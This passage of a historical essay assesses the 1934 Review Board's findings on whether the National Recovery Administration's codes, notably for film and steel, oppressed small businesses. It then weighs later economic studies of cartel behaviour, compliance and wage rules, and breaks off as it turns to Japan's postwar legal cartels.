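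A case in Los Angeles is also ambiguous. The Film Daily (1935) reported that the code authority had put a district manager of the Fox West Coast chain on the local clearance board shortly before the board was due to hear the chain's protests. Fox West Coast was therefore about to help judge its own case. But the manager replaced another man from the same company, and the chain was protesting against a plan that the board had adopted, which suggests that having a seat had not guaranteed it the result it wanted.

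### Rosenblatt's reply

Rosenblatt refused to testify to the Review Board in March 1934 because it would not let him make a statement first, though he offered it his files. The Board's report said he had not adequately protected the independents and therefore recommended moving the film code to another official. In May he answered with a 20-page defence. Senator Gerald Nye, who supported the Board, complained that a third of it was about Rosenblatt himself.

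In the Senate, the Democratic leader Joseph Robinson defended the code by arguing that block booking came from copyright law, which the National Recovery Administration had no power to override, and that no small cinema had complained of closing because of the code. The copyright argument was weak because, as Robinson himself pointed out, the code did limit block booking slightly. His claim about closures covered only six months.

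He had better evidence from Texas, where H. A. Cole, who led the state's independent owners, had told his members that a decision of the Dallas grievance board was the first really good news they had heard in years. Cole wrote that if other boards followed it, his members need no longer fear a chain arriving and taking their business. In July 1934 The Film Daily contacted exhibitors and found general satisfaction with the local boards. But opinion varied from place to place. Around Omaha, a strong majority of some 300 independent owners had given notice in May that they would stop observing the trade rules but keep to the labour rules.

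### Concessions without control

Bertrand and colleagues concluded in 1941 that the majors' control of the industry "remained undisturbed by the code". They also found that independent cinemas had won a number of concessions "because of Government intervention".

One concession let cinemas cancel up to 10% of the films in a block without paying for them, but owners testified that the attached conditions made this right nearly worthless. Another rule limited how many short films a distributor could force on a cinema along with its features. A distributor that supplied 40% of a cinema's features could require the cinema to take up to 40% of its shorts from the same distributor. Newsreels were exempt, and some distributors avoided the limit by charging each cinema the previous year's average payment for shorts, no matter how few it now took.

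Many of the concessions ended when the Supreme Court struck down the codes in May 1935. Some distributors kept a cancellation clause in their contracts, but Bertrand and colleagues suspected that this was largely a political gesture to help them resist a law against block booking. Antitrust cases later imposed stronger limits. In a 1940 settlement, the five majors with cinemas agreed that, for a limited period, they would sell features in groups of no more than five. Rulings in 1948 and 1949 then separated the studios from their cinemas, according to *The Postwar Motion Picture Industry*.

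The concessions are evidence that supervision mattered, since the majors had resisted similar demands for years. It is much less clear that the reserved seats mattered. Eligibility for them depended on ownership, so a vice president of Universal could fill one, and the independents did not choose their own representatives. Variety reported that by March 1934 their main association wanted Kuykendall off the code authority.

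The Review Board proposed to give the majors, the independents and the government five seats each on the code authority, and to let cinema owners elect the grievance boards. For clearance disputes it wanted nine-member boards, with four members from later-run cinemas, two from first-run cinemas, two from distributors and one from the government. The Board described this as a clear majority for the independents. But if first-run cinemas and distributors voted in their own interest for long waits, as the Board had assumed when it criticised the existing boards, the vote would be tied at four to four and the government's representative would decide.

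## The 1934 Review Board, its findings and its critics

The Review Board that criticised the steel and film codes began as a bargain between Hugh Johnson, the head of the National Recovery Administration, and Senator Gerald Nye of North Dakota. Early in 1934 Nye and Senator William Borah of Idaho were attacking the codes on behalf of small businesses. After six weeks of well-publicised negotiations, Johnson and Nye agreed on a board to hear those businesses' complaints. Donald Richberg, the agency's general counsel, wanted Clarence Darrow on it. Darrow, then almost 77, was the most famous lawyer in the country, and Richberg had known him for years. Johnson nominated Darrow as chairman, a choice he later put down to "a moment of total aberration", as Hannon recounts.

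### Why Darrow went to the President

Johnson expected the Board to work for him. He offered it some of his staff and set aside offices near his own. According to Lowell Mason, a Chicago lawyer who became the Board's counsel, Johnson told the members to look into the codes and let him know if they were all right. When Darrow asked what would happen if they were not, Johnson said the Board should report that to him too, since he was "the big cheese here".

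Darrow turned down the staff and offices, took rooms at the Willard Hotel and went to see Roosevelt. A year later he explained why to the Senate Finance Committee, in hearings published as *Investigation of the National Recovery Administration* (1935). The Board had to find out whether small businesses were faring worst, and he thought the public would distrust its answer if it was too close to the agency it was reviewing. Roosevelt agreed that the Board should report directly to him, and Mason drafted the order.

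*Executive Order 6632* (Roosevelt, 1934) required the Board to report whether any code was designed to promote monopolies or oppress small enterprises, discriminated against small enterprises in operation, or permitted monopolistic practices. If the Board found such a code, it had to specify how the harm came about and recommend changes. These tests closely followed the Recovery Act's own conditions for approving a code, so the Board was checking findings that Johnson's officials had already made, such as the deputy administrator's assurance that the steel code would not oppress small companies. The Board could decide what a code permitted by reading the text, but it needed evidence about actual firms to judge how the code operated.

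Roosevelt appointed six members. Besides Darrow, they were:

- William O. Thompson, Darrow's former law partner
- Fred Mann, a merchant
- Samuel Henry, secretary of the National Association of Retail Druggists
- W. W. Neal, a manufacturer
- John Sinclair, a banker who also wrote a financial column for newspapers

The board's members earned $25 a day and had a budget of $50,000. Roosevelt gave them access to the National Recovery Administration's records and let them hire legal and technical staff without following civil service rules, but he did not give them the power to subpoena witnesses. Darrow also brought in Charles Edward Russell, a Pulitzer Prize winner who had made his name exposing big companies' misconduct and had once belonged to the Socialist Party.

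### Fifty-seven hearings

In just under four months the Board held 57 public hearings, took up 3,375 complaints and examined 34 codes. These were only about 6% of all the codes, but they covered industries employing more than half of the workers under codes. Darrow expected Roosevelt to close the Board before long, so he chose the biggest codes, including those for steel, oil and film. He told the Senate Finance Committee that Roosevelt had sent him three letters in about three months asking him to hurry, the first after two or three weeks.

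The Board cannot have looked closely at most of the complaints it received. It received about 59 for every hearing and 99 for every code. It spent $45,000 in all, including the members' pay, or $13 a complaint. It finished its first report, on eight codes, eight weeks after Roosevelt created the Board.

One example of the evidence comes from a hearing on the film code in late March. According to Motion Picture Daily's *Seek Reopen Code to Aid Minorities* (1934), Mason called Russell Hardy, an antitrust lawyer at the Department of Justice, who listed complaints his department had received about the big film companies. These included refusing to supply a cinema unless it charged the ticket prices they had set. Mason then asked him to assume that the big producers controlled the code authority and allowed these practices to continue, and asked whether that would be monopolistic without the Recovery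 Act's protection. Hardy said yes, but this was a legal opinion about an assumption that the Board still had to prove.

Two cinema owners, from New Jersey and Ohio, testified the same day that they had found it harder to get films once the producers had their own cinemas nearby. Mason did not explain how one owner's story related to the code. Their testimony supports the view that the majors were using their power against independents, but the majors had been powerful for years and the code was only four months old. To blame the code, the Board needed to show that the code had made matters worse or had stopped someone from fixing them.

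### The three reports

Roosevelt received the first report on 4 May and promised to publish it within days if it was "not too profane". Instead he sent it to the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice and the National Recovery Administration for study. The public saw it on 20 May, with a long reply from Johnson and a dissent from Sinclair. The three documents ran to about 150,000 words.

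The report covered the codes for steel, film, soft coal, cleaning and dyeing, retail solid fuel, ice, electrical manufacturing and rubber footwear. The Board had received more complaints about the film code than about any other, and it described small film businesses as "cruelly oppressed".

The Board gave the same explanation for coal, ice and electrical manufacturing as for steel and film. The fullest account is in a Communist pamphlet, Thompson, van Kleeck and Browder's *NRA From Within* (1934). According to the Labor Research Association, which wrote the pamphlet's foreword, the Board found that price-fixing rules and the largest companies' domination of the code authorities were oppressing small firms or driving them out of business.

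These three industries had little in common. General Electric and Westinghouse were much larger than most other makers of electrical equipment, soft coal came from thousands of mines, and ice was sold locally because it melted in transit. If the largest firms took charge in all three, the likely cause was the way the government had designed the codes, not something peculiar to one industry. But investigators who settled on an explanation early would also tend to find it everywhere. Darrow admitted to the senators that, before he had heard any evidence in the regular way, he had formed a "tentative idea" that the codes favoured the rich.

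The most notorious example of a price floor came from the cleaning and dyeing trade. In April 1934, while the Board was sitting, a New Jersey court fined an immigrant tailor named Jacob Maged $100 and sentenced him to 30 days in jail for pressing a suit for 35 cents when the code's minimum was 40. According to the account Hannon quotes, Maged served three days and apparently never paid the fine. His case shows that officials punished very small businesses for discounting, but not that a large competitor wanted them to. The people who gained from the floor may have been other tailors on the same street.

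Darrow submitted the second report on 8 June and leaked it to the press because he was annoyed by the delay to the first. The government published it on 11 June. The third and last report followed on 28 June. In its conclusions, the Board said that virtually every one of the 34 codes had "offered an opportunity for the more powerful and more profitable interests to seize control", or to extend control they already had.

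Although this claim about control is sweeping, it implies fairly little about harm. An opportunity to take over a code authority doesn't prove that anyone did so, or that small firms lost money as a result.

### Darrow on small tyre makers

Darrow set out the economic argument most clearly in his testimony to the Senate Finance Committee on 20 March 1935, using tyres as his example. A few companies advertise their tyres nationally, he said, and most motorists buy those brands. A small maker can produce a tyre just as good, but it has no money for advertising and could wait "until doomsday" for customers to come looking. So it sells to department stores, which run their own tests, and shoppers trust those tests as readily as a manufacturer's.

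A small tyre maker saves the cost of advertising, so it can charge less than the famous brands. It also has to, because a low price is the only reason for shoppers to choose its tyres. Once a code makes everyone charge the same price, Darrow argued, "the big man is going to get the business". He added that governments usually regulate a powerful company's prices by setting a maximum, whereas the codes set a minimum and no maximum.

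The argument is sound in principle. The small tyre maker is in the same position as the maker of the little-known soap, except that it depends on a few large buyers. If it sells mainly through one department store, it could lose most of its business when that store switches to a national brand. But Darrow gave no figures for the sales that small makers had lost, or for what they now earned on the rest. The Board's first report had not dealt with tyres, because the rubber code it covered was for footwear.

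Senator James Couzens asked Darrow for specific cases in which the codes had damaged a small business. Darrow said the Board had received letters almost every day, many from small lumber firms in the West and South, and that people were still writing to tell him of firms that had closed. Mason added that the Board had handed all its letters to the National Recovery Administration. Darrow admitted he could not "very definitely" give Couzens what he wanted.

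He did say that small businesses would have suffered without the codes, but "to no such extent". He offered nothing to back up this comparison.

Darrow gave a better-supported answer when Senator William King asked who had promoted and enforced the codes. He replied that the large companies had, "without an exception", and that they did not even deny it. The senators could check at least part of this by looking up who had submitted each code and who sat on its code authority.

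### Sinclair's dissent

John Sinclair refused to sign the first report and resigned from the Board on 7 May. In his minority report to Roosevelt, he wrote that the Board's "fatal weakness" was its failure to hire experts in code law and economic research at the start. Without them, he argued, it could not make sense of the mass of testimony. He considered its conclusions incomplete and sometimes misleading because it had relied on a small amount of direct evidence, most of it from one side.

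He was harsher in public. He told the press that Darrow was behaving as a "special pleader" when the job called for careful research, and that Darrow and Russell had chosen the staff, planned the inquiry and written the report with no real involvement from the other members.

The Board lacked experts even though it had money to hire them. It returned $5,000 of its budget unspent, enough to pay an economist for 200 days at the $25 a day that its members earned. Darrow also had the authority to hire technical staff, and he could have used the National Recovery Administration's files without borrowing its people. He could fairly answer that Roosevelt kept telling him to hurry.

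His behaviour after the report came out also fits Sinclair's description. According to The Film Daily's *Darrow Would Have President Hear Exhibs* (1934), he planned to bring a group of New York cinema owners to Washington to tell Roosevelt their stories in person. A lawyer would do this for his clients, but it is an odd thing for the head of a fact-finding board to do. Still, Roosevelt might have benefited from hearing from small businesses that seldom had access to him.

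### Johnson and the unions reply

Johnson wrote to Roosevelt on 15 May that he had never seen a more "superficial, intemperate, and inaccurate document". He complained that his officials had spent days and weeks negotiating each code, while the Board had judged it after a few hours of prejudiced testimony. He asked Roosevelt to abolish the Board at once. Johnson was defending his own agency, and long negotiations with an industry's leaders did not guarantee that a code was fair to everyone else. But he was right that the Board had worked very fast.

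Darrow answered on 21 May that the Board had been asked about monopoly and the oppression of small firms, and had found both in certain industries. Johnson replied that the Board had not specified where the monopolistic practices were, and could have written its generalities without holding any hearings. The charge was serious because Roosevelt's order had required the Board to be specific.

The Board's work on film does not deserve Johnson's criticism. *New Setup of Code Asked by Review Board* (1934), a Motion Picture Daily article based on a leak, listed detailed proposals. The Board wanted to delete the rule linking short films to features, end the distributors' control over ticket prices, and have a new commission work out a "right to buy" films as a substitute for block booking. If the commission missed a 1 August deadline, the Board wanted the code to ban block booking outright. Johnson's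 criticism applies much better to the third report's verdict on virtually all 34 codes.

The National Recovery Administration's Labor Advisory Board, whose members included the union leaders William Green, Sidney Hillman and John L. Lewis, accused the Review Board of condemning the codes without considering the millions of workers who depended on them. It also said that the Review Board could not champion both small businesses and consumers, comparing this to trying to ride horses going in opposite directions.

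They had noticed a real difficulty, since a price floor that costs consumers money can protect a small firm. Thompson answered that the small businessman was a consumer too and had to buy goods at monopoly prices (statement reprinted in Thompson and colleagues). That reply works well for a small steel mill that buys its raw steel from a larger competitor, but is less convincing for a tailor, whose main cost is his own labour. The Review Board could not find out how many small firms the higher prices had helped.

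### The statement on socialised ownership

Much of the damage to the Board's reputation came from a five-page "special and supplementary report" that most of its members had not signed. Thompson wrote it and persuaded Darrow to sign it with him, and they released it on the same day as the first report.

Darrow and Thompson also made a practical criticism of how the government supervised the codes. Congress had set up the Federal Trade Commission twenty years earlier to prevent monopoly, but now the industries' own organisations ran the codes and controlled most of the information that would reveal a violation. Darrow and Thompson thought this amounted to asking lawbreakers "to sit in judgment upon and to condemn themselves". As a next step, they proposed moving investigation and enforcement to the Commission.

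But they did not think this would save small businesses for long. Modern industry produced so much, they argued, that a return to open competition would push down prices and wages and cause repeated depressions. Competition under the codes would give control to the largest producers. A large combination could take its profit at any stage of production, for example by charging more for raw materials or paying less for a small supplier's goods. A small firm, which worked at only one stage, would fail. They concluded that the country had to choose between monopoly backed by the government and a planned economy with "socialized ownership and control".

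The statement contradicted the main report, in which the Board had recommended better-balanced code authorities and fairer rules for small firms. Those changes would be pointless if small firms were doomed anyway. Because Darrow, the chairman, had signed the statement, the public took it for the Board's own view. Johnson said that the Board had decided the country's only hope was "the socialism of Karl Marx and Soviet Russia". Darrow protested that the statement had no more to do with the Board's report than "a chapter from St. Luke", but by then few people were paying attention.

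Thompson resigned in mid-June. A press cable, *Trend of N.R.A. Leads to Fascism*, reported him as saying that only a government of workers and farmers could plan production for use instead of profit. His remark made it even easier to dismiss the Board as a group of radicals, although Thompson had refused to sign its second report and Mann, Henry and Neal had not signed the statement.

The Board's findings could be correct even if its remedy was bad. Darrow's views on socialism do not affect, for example, how many seats the film companies held on their code authority. His opinions matter more where the Board asked people to trust its judgement, such as on how badly small firms had suffered. In 1935 Senator Alben Barkley asked him whether the codes had speeded up the end of child labour. Darrow said he didn't know, and that he hated to give them any credit. When Barkley mentioned a plan to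 cut the number of codes from about 600 to about 180, Darrow said he would cut it "to nothing".

### Were the hearings one-sided?

Mason defended the hearings in a 1934 article. He wrote that Darrow had insisted on notifying every code authority of the hearings that concerned it, so that its members could come and contradict anything false. After a complainant testified, the code authority or its lawyer could cross-examine him. Mason wrote that the National Recovery Administration did not allow cross-examination at its own hearings.

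If that is how the Board usually worked, Sinclair and Johnson exaggerated. But Mason was the Board's own lawyer, and the film hearings cast some doubt on his account. Motion Picture Daily reported that Darrow scheduled a second session for a Thursday even after hearing that the code authority would meet in New York that day. The majors later sent in a written brief, but according to the leaked account in Motion Picture Daily, the Board ignored it on the ground that the companies meant to "discredit" the witnesses who had complained. Cross-examination is meant to discredit witnesses, and a board that allowed it in person had no obvious reason to disregard the same challenge on paper. The Board reportedly also stated that courts had repeatedly found block booking illegal, without dealing with the case in which federal courts had overturned the Commission's order against Paramount's predecessor.

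The large companies share the blame for the gaps in the evidence. Darrow told the Senate Finance Committee that it took some effort to get a steel company to appear. The company finally sent a senior lawyer from its legal department, who called one witness and questioned him at length about where and how he lived. When Darrow told him to get to the point, the lawyer said this was only preliminary. At noon he left, saying he would not return until he had a proper opportunity to testify. An oil company appeared for half a day. The Board had no subpoena power, so it could not make either company come back or produce its accounts.

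This report has only Darrow's account of the steel hearing, and an impatient chairman may have given the lawyer a reason to leave. Even so, the companies had the cost and sales figures that could have shown whether small rivals were losing business because of the codes, so they have little ground to complain that the Board reached its conclusions without them.

### Control and harm in the Board's evidence

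The Board's case was strongest on who controlled the codes, because it could rely on documents that anyone could check rather than on the word of angry witnesses. These documents could establish who had drafted a code, how members voted and who sat on the code authority. They showed that steel companies' votes were allotted by sales and that the major studios held most of the seats on the film code authority. The Board's reading of what the codes permitted is also fairly reliable, apart from its handling of the law on block booking.

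The Board's evidence of harm consisted largely of individual complaints. These can show that a rule hurt a particular firm, if the Board tested the account and ruled out the Depression as the cause, but not how common the harm was. Small firms that were thriving behind a price floor had little reason to attend the hearings. If two industries had 500 small firms each, the code might be ruining 400 firms in one, while in the other it ruined 40 and helped the rest. If 40 harmed owners from each industry could afford the trip to Washington, the Board would hear 40 complaints about each code and could not tell which was ruining more firms.

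Darrow took the largest industries, so his 34 codes are also weak evidence about the other 500 or so. Many of those covered small trades where there may have been no giant company to take control. The hearings revealed little about blocked entry, since firms that never opened could not complain.

Leverett Lyon and colleagues at the Brookings Institution reached a similar view in their 1935 study of the National Recovery Administration. In a passage Hannon quotes, they judged the Board "ill equipped" to gather and analyse evidence. But they also thought its existence was "of very great importance", because throughout the spring of 1934 it kept reminding the public, the President and the agency that something was wrong with the codes. The historian Stephen Sniegoski, writing in 1990, agreed that the Board was partisan and had set out to make a case. He credited it with a major part in the agency's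 downfall because it gave a hearing to small businesses, whose complaints did most to turn Congress against the codes.

### What the government changed

In early June 1934 the National Recovery Administration announced a new policy on price fixing. The Review Board was delighted, and declared in a statement on 9 June that the agency had accepted the Board's findings and that the monopolistic practices it had exposed would now be "curbed and abolished".

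Thompson had not signed this statement, and he criticised it in detail in his resignation letter. Johnson had said that the new policy "does not affect codes already approved", and practically all the major industries already had codes. According to the agency's own research division, 68% of 325 codes it had studied, or about 220, contained price-fixing provisions of some kind. Thompson noted that the task of amending these provisions was left to the authorities running the approved codes, who were often the people who had asked for them.

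His criticism of the policy holds up well. The policy promised no relief to small firms already under a price floor unless their code authority or the President acted. That summer the government did relax the existing codes for one group of buyers, public purchasing agents, who had to accept the lowest bid and had complained of receiving identical bids based on filed prices. A new order let firms bid up to 15% below those prices. This gave small suppliers some chance to compete for public contracts, but not for private customers.

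The amendments to the steel code had also followed soon after the first report. When Barkley asked how many of the Board's recommendations the government had adopted, Darrow said he had not heard of any. He added that Mason, who knew more about it, thought officials had carried out many of them, but neither man gave the committee a list.

Darrow resigned when he submitted the third report, and Roosevelt abolished the Board on 30 June. Johnson, whose drinking and temper had made him a liability, stayed until 24 September. Roosevelt replaced him with a five-member board that Richberg dominated. The administration then asked Congress to renew the Recovery Act for two years with far fewer codes, covering only business that crossed state lines or materially affected business that did. Congress was still considering the bill when the Supreme Court struck down the codes.

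## What the records of all the American codes show

The Review Board looked at 34 codes and relied heavily on firms that came forward to complain. Economists have since studied the texts of hundreds of codes, the government's enforcement records, monthly output figures and individual factories' returns to the Census of Manufactures. But most of this research is about whether the codes worked as cartels or whether firms obeyed them, and a successful cartel may help or hurt its small members.

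### What the codes contained

Every code regulated wages and hours, but the other rules varied widely. *Cartels or Fair Competition?* (1999), by the economist Jason Taylor, gives figures for 677 codes. Other counts range from about 550 to 765, probably because some include more of the supplementary codes that covered branches of an industry.

| Type of rule | Codes | Share of 677 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule on prices | at least 560 | 83% |
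| Price filing, as in steel | 451 | 67% |
| Production quotas | 91 | 13% |

At most 117 codes had no price rule, so the Board's complaint about price floors could apply to most industries. A small firm under a code without a price rule had mainly wages, hours and paperwork to worry about. Relatively few firms had a quota that froze their share of the market.

Some price rules restricted discounters more than others. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) quotes the fishing tackle code, which banned sales below the "reasonable cost of production and distribution". A small manufacturer with low costs could keep discounting under that rule if the code authority used each firm's own costs, but not if it used an industry average. Shoe manufacturers had to charge more for extras such as special boxes. Hosiery firms had to report their shipments weekly and their production, costs, stocks,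 equipment, wages and hours monthly, which was another fixed compliance cost.

Some codes also restricted investment. The record of the Senate Finance Committee's 1935 hearings lists limits on new machinery in the codes for air transport, alloy castings, glassware and asphalt roofing, among others.

### The pencil makers' proposal

Taylor chose one proposed code at random from a stack of several hundred, and it contained an unusually complete set of barriers to new firms. The Lead Pencil Institute submitted it in August 1933. Pencil factories were running at 35% of capacity, and the Institute blamed makers of cheap, low-quality pencils for driving the better manufacturers out of business.

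The Institute wanted to cap each factory's share of the industry's sales. Any new capacity that entered the trade after the Recovery Act became law would get no share. Existing firms could not expand until the industry had run at 80% of capacity for six months. With capacity unchanged, reaching 80% would have required output to rise to about 2.3 times its 1933 level. The steel code banned new furnaces, but it at least let a company sell as much as its existing plant could make.

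The proposal also fixed the dimensions of the pencil, the lead and the eraser, and banned special labels on packages. Anyone who sold sharpened pencils had to charge an extra 25 cents a gross. Manufacturers had to publish their prices, and an accountant from the Institute would audit them every quarter. These rules would have made it hard for a small maker to attract buyers with an unusual pencil, and even harder with a cheap one.

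This was the industry's proposal, which still had to go through a public hearing, and officials generally disliked blatant price-fixing. The proposal is good evidence of what one group of established manufacturers wanted, but much weaker evidence of what the government allowed. Also, the makers of cheap pencils were not necessarily small.

Newcomers had entered the paper plate industry before it had a code. The National Recovery Administration's *Code of Fair Competition for the Food Dish and Pulp and Paper* (1934) records that the number of plants rose from 12 in 1929 to 30 in 1933, during the worst years of the Depression. The code, which Hugh Johnson approved in February 1934, required price filing and banned sales below cost. Neither rule stopped anyone from opening a new plant, but a newcomer could no longer win its first customers by selling at a loss.

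### Did firms stop competing?

The price rules can hardly have ruined the discounters if they had no effect on prices. Cement is a good way to test for an effect because it is heavy and expensive to move, so a plant competes mainly with its neighbours. Suppose it costs the nearest rival $2.00 to deliver a barrel to a builder. A competing plant has to charge slightly less. If a rise in the price of coal adds 10 cents to the rival's costs, the plant can raise its own price by nearly 10 cents. Once the two have agreed on a price, the rival's coal costs should affect the plant's price much less.

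Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, ran this test on records of individual plants from 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. Before the Recovery Act, a plant charged more when its nearest neighbour had higher costs. After the Act, this link disappeared. This is strong evidence of collusion, but it doesn't show which plants gained. Small plants with high costs would have benefited from weaker price competition with efficient neighbours, while small plants with low costs would have lost their best way of winning business.

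The results for macaroni are less clear-cut. Vickers and Ziebarth, in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* (2014), also used census returns from individual plants. After the Act, prices responded less to costs, differed less from plant to plant and became more persistent, which suggests collusion, but the margin between price and cost did not change. A price floor that stopped the cheapest sellers from discounting would explain the smaller differences between plants' prices. If those sellers were mostly small, they lost an advantage without gaining a wider margin, but the industry-wide result can't confirm that they were small.

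Studies of many industries at once mostly point to some collusion. Taylor (2007), in *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance*, followed 66 industries month by month and found significantly slower output growth while their codes were in force. Industries with complex codes restricted output more successfully than those with simple ones. Schuldt and Taylor (2018), in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance*, found that industries that already had a trade association were better at cutting output or raising prices. Both results suggest that established, well-organised firms got the most out of the codes. But both studies measured output or prices for whole industries, so the gains may have gone to large members, small members or both.

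Taylor and Klein put the slowdown at about 0.6 percentage points a month, or roughly 11% of output over eighteen months. Growth was slower still, by 1.2 points a month, between July 1933 and the date when an industry got its code. They suggest that firms were already colluding while negotiating the codes. Even so, this earlier slowdown makes it harder to attribute the later one to particular clauses.

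Taylor's 1999 article also found that the codes had no significant effect on durable goods output or on prices for the economy as a whole, after controlling for wages and government spending. Michael Weinstein's earlier study estimated that the codes raised prices by about 14% a year. Economy-wide figures combine industries that obeyed their codes with industries that ignored them, so the cement result is probably a better guide to what a code could do when it worked.

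### Codes that small firms may have written

The Review Board thought the largest companies had taken over the codes. Alexander (1997), in *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries Under the National Recovery Administration*, argues nearly the opposite for industries where some firms had much higher costs than others. She says progressive officials let majorities of small, high-cost firms impose codes on the rest. The high-cost firms designed the codes to suit themselves and expected the government to enforce them. When it did not, the low-cost firms went back to undercutting their rivals.

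Her main case is the macaroni industry. According to Taylor and Klein's summary, the head of the macaroni code, G. G. Hoskins, pleaded with officials throughout 1934 to prosecute large manufacturers who were allegedly breaking the code's price rules. Different departments of the National Recovery Administration gave conflicting opinions on whether the rules were legal. In January 1935 Hoskins wrote that the members had come to believe that all the statements about enforcing the code "have been false".

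Alexander also looked at other manufacturing industries in the census. She had no direct measure of how unequal firms' costs were, so she used the change in average plant size between 1929 and 1933. Industries that scored higher on this measure had weaker profits under the codes. Taylor and Klein report that she called the analysis "very rough".

This study of why firms stopped complying assumes that small firms were in control, and the census figures do not test that assumption. Still, the macaroni case is hard to reconcile with the Board's general verdict. A small macaroni maker with high costs needed the price floor, and its grievance was that larger rivals could ignore the floor.

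Alexander and the Board may both be right about different industries. Steel companies voted by sales, so the small mills could never have outvoted U.S. Steel. In an industry with many small firms, the small firms could outvote the large ones if officials counted firms instead of sales. The two counts could differ widely, as the National Recovery Administration's *Code of Fair Competition for the Radio Broadcasting Industry* (1933) shows. The association that submitted it had about 45% of the stations but more than 83% of the business, so its average member was about six times as large as the average station outside. Roosevelt approved the code even though most stations were not members.

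### Breaking the codes

Rules written by large firms do little harm to small firms that can ignore them. In October 1933 the National Recovery Administration set up a Compliance Division, with about 1,400 staff in 54 offices, to handle complaints of violations. Taylor and Klein give the totals up to May 1935, when the codes ended.

| Stage | Cases | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to state and branch offices | 155,102 | 100% |
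| Valid complaints that state offices handled themselves | 88,872 | 57% |
| Referred to Washington | 7,136 | 4.6% |
| Passed to the agency's lawyers | 2,064 | 1.3% |
| Reached the courts | 564 | 0.4% |

About one complaint in 275 ended up in court, and many of those cases were still pending when the Supreme Court struck down the codes. For example, the little-known soap maker who earns $100 a week by discounting and $80 by obeying the price floor gains $20 a week by cheating. At odds of one in 275, a $500 fine costs $1.82 on average. Each day was a separate offence, but even twenty fines, or $10,000, would cost about $36 on average, less than the gain from two weeks of discounting.

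Few business owners could have known these odds in 1933. They also worried about the Blue Eagle, an emblem that firms could display if they complied. Roosevelt urged shoppers to avoid businesses without it, and Johnson predicted "economic death" for a firm that lost it. Taylor and Klein express the decision as a comparison of expected costs and gains. A firm obeys if

θ₁B + θ₂F ≥ D + γ,

where B is the business it would lose along with the emblem, F is the cost of a fine or prison sentence, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances it assigns to each. On the other side, D is the extra profit from breaking the cartel's rules and γ is the cost of complying, chiefly higher wages.

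The legal penalties never changed, but Taylor and Klein argue that firms gradually stopped believing in them. The agency did not take away a Blue Eagle until October 1933, when it ordered a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana, to surrender his. Taylor and Klein checked 200 newspaper advertisements a week to measure firms' faith in the emblem. The share carrying the Blue Eagle peaked at 44% in autumn 1933, then fell to about 22% by January 1934 and around 5% a year later.

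Their estimates imply that output growth in industries with codes was about 3.8 points a month lower when 40% of advertisements carried the emblem, but 0.7 points higher when only 5% did. They acknowledge that the emblem may have lost its value because the cartels were collapsing. The figures therefore do not prove that fear of losing the emblem kept firms in line, but they do suggest that the codes had the most effect in their first months. Complaints about violations of trade rules peaked in April and May 1934, so the Review Board was hearing stories of oppression while many firms were giving up on compliance.

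The totals do not separate small violators from large ones. Theory is little help, because a low-cost firm gains by undercutting its rivals, and a high-cost firm may also want to exceed a quota that ignores its costs. But small firms must often have been among the violators. In Lincoln, Nebraska, the local compliance board estimated that only 30% of firms were obeying the codes, although almost all displayed the Blue Eagle. The board's members resigned in December 1933 because Washington had done nothing about the cases they had sent.

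The penalties could be severe for the few whom officials did pursue. Jacob Maged, the New Jersey tailor, went to jail over a five-cent discount. Officials also prosecuted Fred Perkins, a battery maker in York, Pennsylvania, for paying less than the minimum wage. According to the Senate Finance Committee's record of his case, which includes affidavits from his employees, Newton D. Baker defended him voluntarily. A $500 fine equalled 1,250 hours of labour at 40 cents an hour, which could be crippling for a workshop but trivial for a steel company.

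Prosecutors pursued large businesses as well as small ones. The agency's chief lawyer, Blackwell Smith, proposed making examples of "locally well known chiselers", and on 1 March 1934 the agency called for 12 large firms to lose the Blue Eagle and referred ten of them to the Department of Justice. The risk to any one small firm was low, but an owner who worked alone could not send a lawyer in his place or keep his shop open if he was jailed.

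### Evidence on small and Southern firms

The studies of collusion and compliance were not designed to measure how the codes affected firms of different sizes, which is hard to do for this period.

The census of manufactures was taken only every two years, and neither 1933 nor 1935 fell wholly under the cement code. The National Recovery Administration's *Code of fair competition for the cement industry* (1933) is dated 27 November 1933, and the codes ended in May 1935. Other codes were even shorter-lived; zinc producers got theirs only in March 1935. Demand was also recovering, so a small firm that grew after 1933 might have grown faster without a code. Compliance was uneven too, and a small firm that survived may have done so by cheating.

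The wage rules are better documented. Taylor and Klein cite a study of 578 codes, of which 338, covering 55% of the employees, set a minimum of 40 cents an hour or more. Only 14 set 30 cents or less. The average wage rose from 35 to 43 cents in the Act's first year. For a small Southern workshop paying 25 cents, a 40-cent minimum would raise the wage bill by 60%. If wages were 40% of its costs, its total costs would rise by 24%. A mechanised Northern rival already paying 45 cents would not have to change anything. The workshop might recover some of the increase through higher prices, but its advantage over the rival would shrink or disappear.

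Some codes softened the effect by setting lower minimum wages for particular regions, as the steel code did for most of the South. Outcomes in the South seem to have varied by industry. The North Carolina History Project's *National Recovery Administration* describes the textile code as almost entirely bad for the state's producers and workers, but finds that furniture company owners suffered no significant harm and that limits on production raised furniture prices. The textile industry also had a persistent surplus of goods and a three-week general strike in September 1934, so the wage minimum cannot explain all of the harm. The comparison also does not separate small mills from large ones.

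A few collective decisions are somewhat more informative than individual complaints. In November 1933, 85% of the restaurants in Chambersburg, Pennsylvania, gave up their Blue Eagles, saying their code was ruining them. In 1935, the Senate Finance Committee heard that millers had opposed their code by seven to one in an American Millers Association referendum, with small millers especially hostile. Satisfied millers could vote too, but a vote against the code could as easily reflect dislike of its wage and hours rules as a loss of business to larger mills.

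## Japan's legal cartels and the complaints of small firms

The American codes lasted less than two years, and many firms soon stopped obeying them. Japan allowed cartels on a large scale from the 1950s to the 1990s, long enough for firms to grow under them or enter despite opposition. Small firms formed most of these cartels, and some of the loudest objections came from already large companies.

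The cartels were exceptions to the Antimonopoly Law of 1947, which prohibited nearly every kind of cartel. The Japanese parliament passed it at the insistence of American occupation officials, who regarded Japan's big family-owned business groups as a source of militarism. The law was stricter than American law, according to Ohata and Kurosawa in *Policy transfer and its limits*. Japan's earlier policy had been close to that of the Recovery Act. A 1931 law allowed the government to order all companies in an important industry to follow a cartel's rules once two-thirds of them had joined it. Many senior officials of the 1950s had started their careers under that system, and exemptions from the Antimonopoly Law multiplied as soon as the occupation ended in 1952.

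### Who applied and who approved

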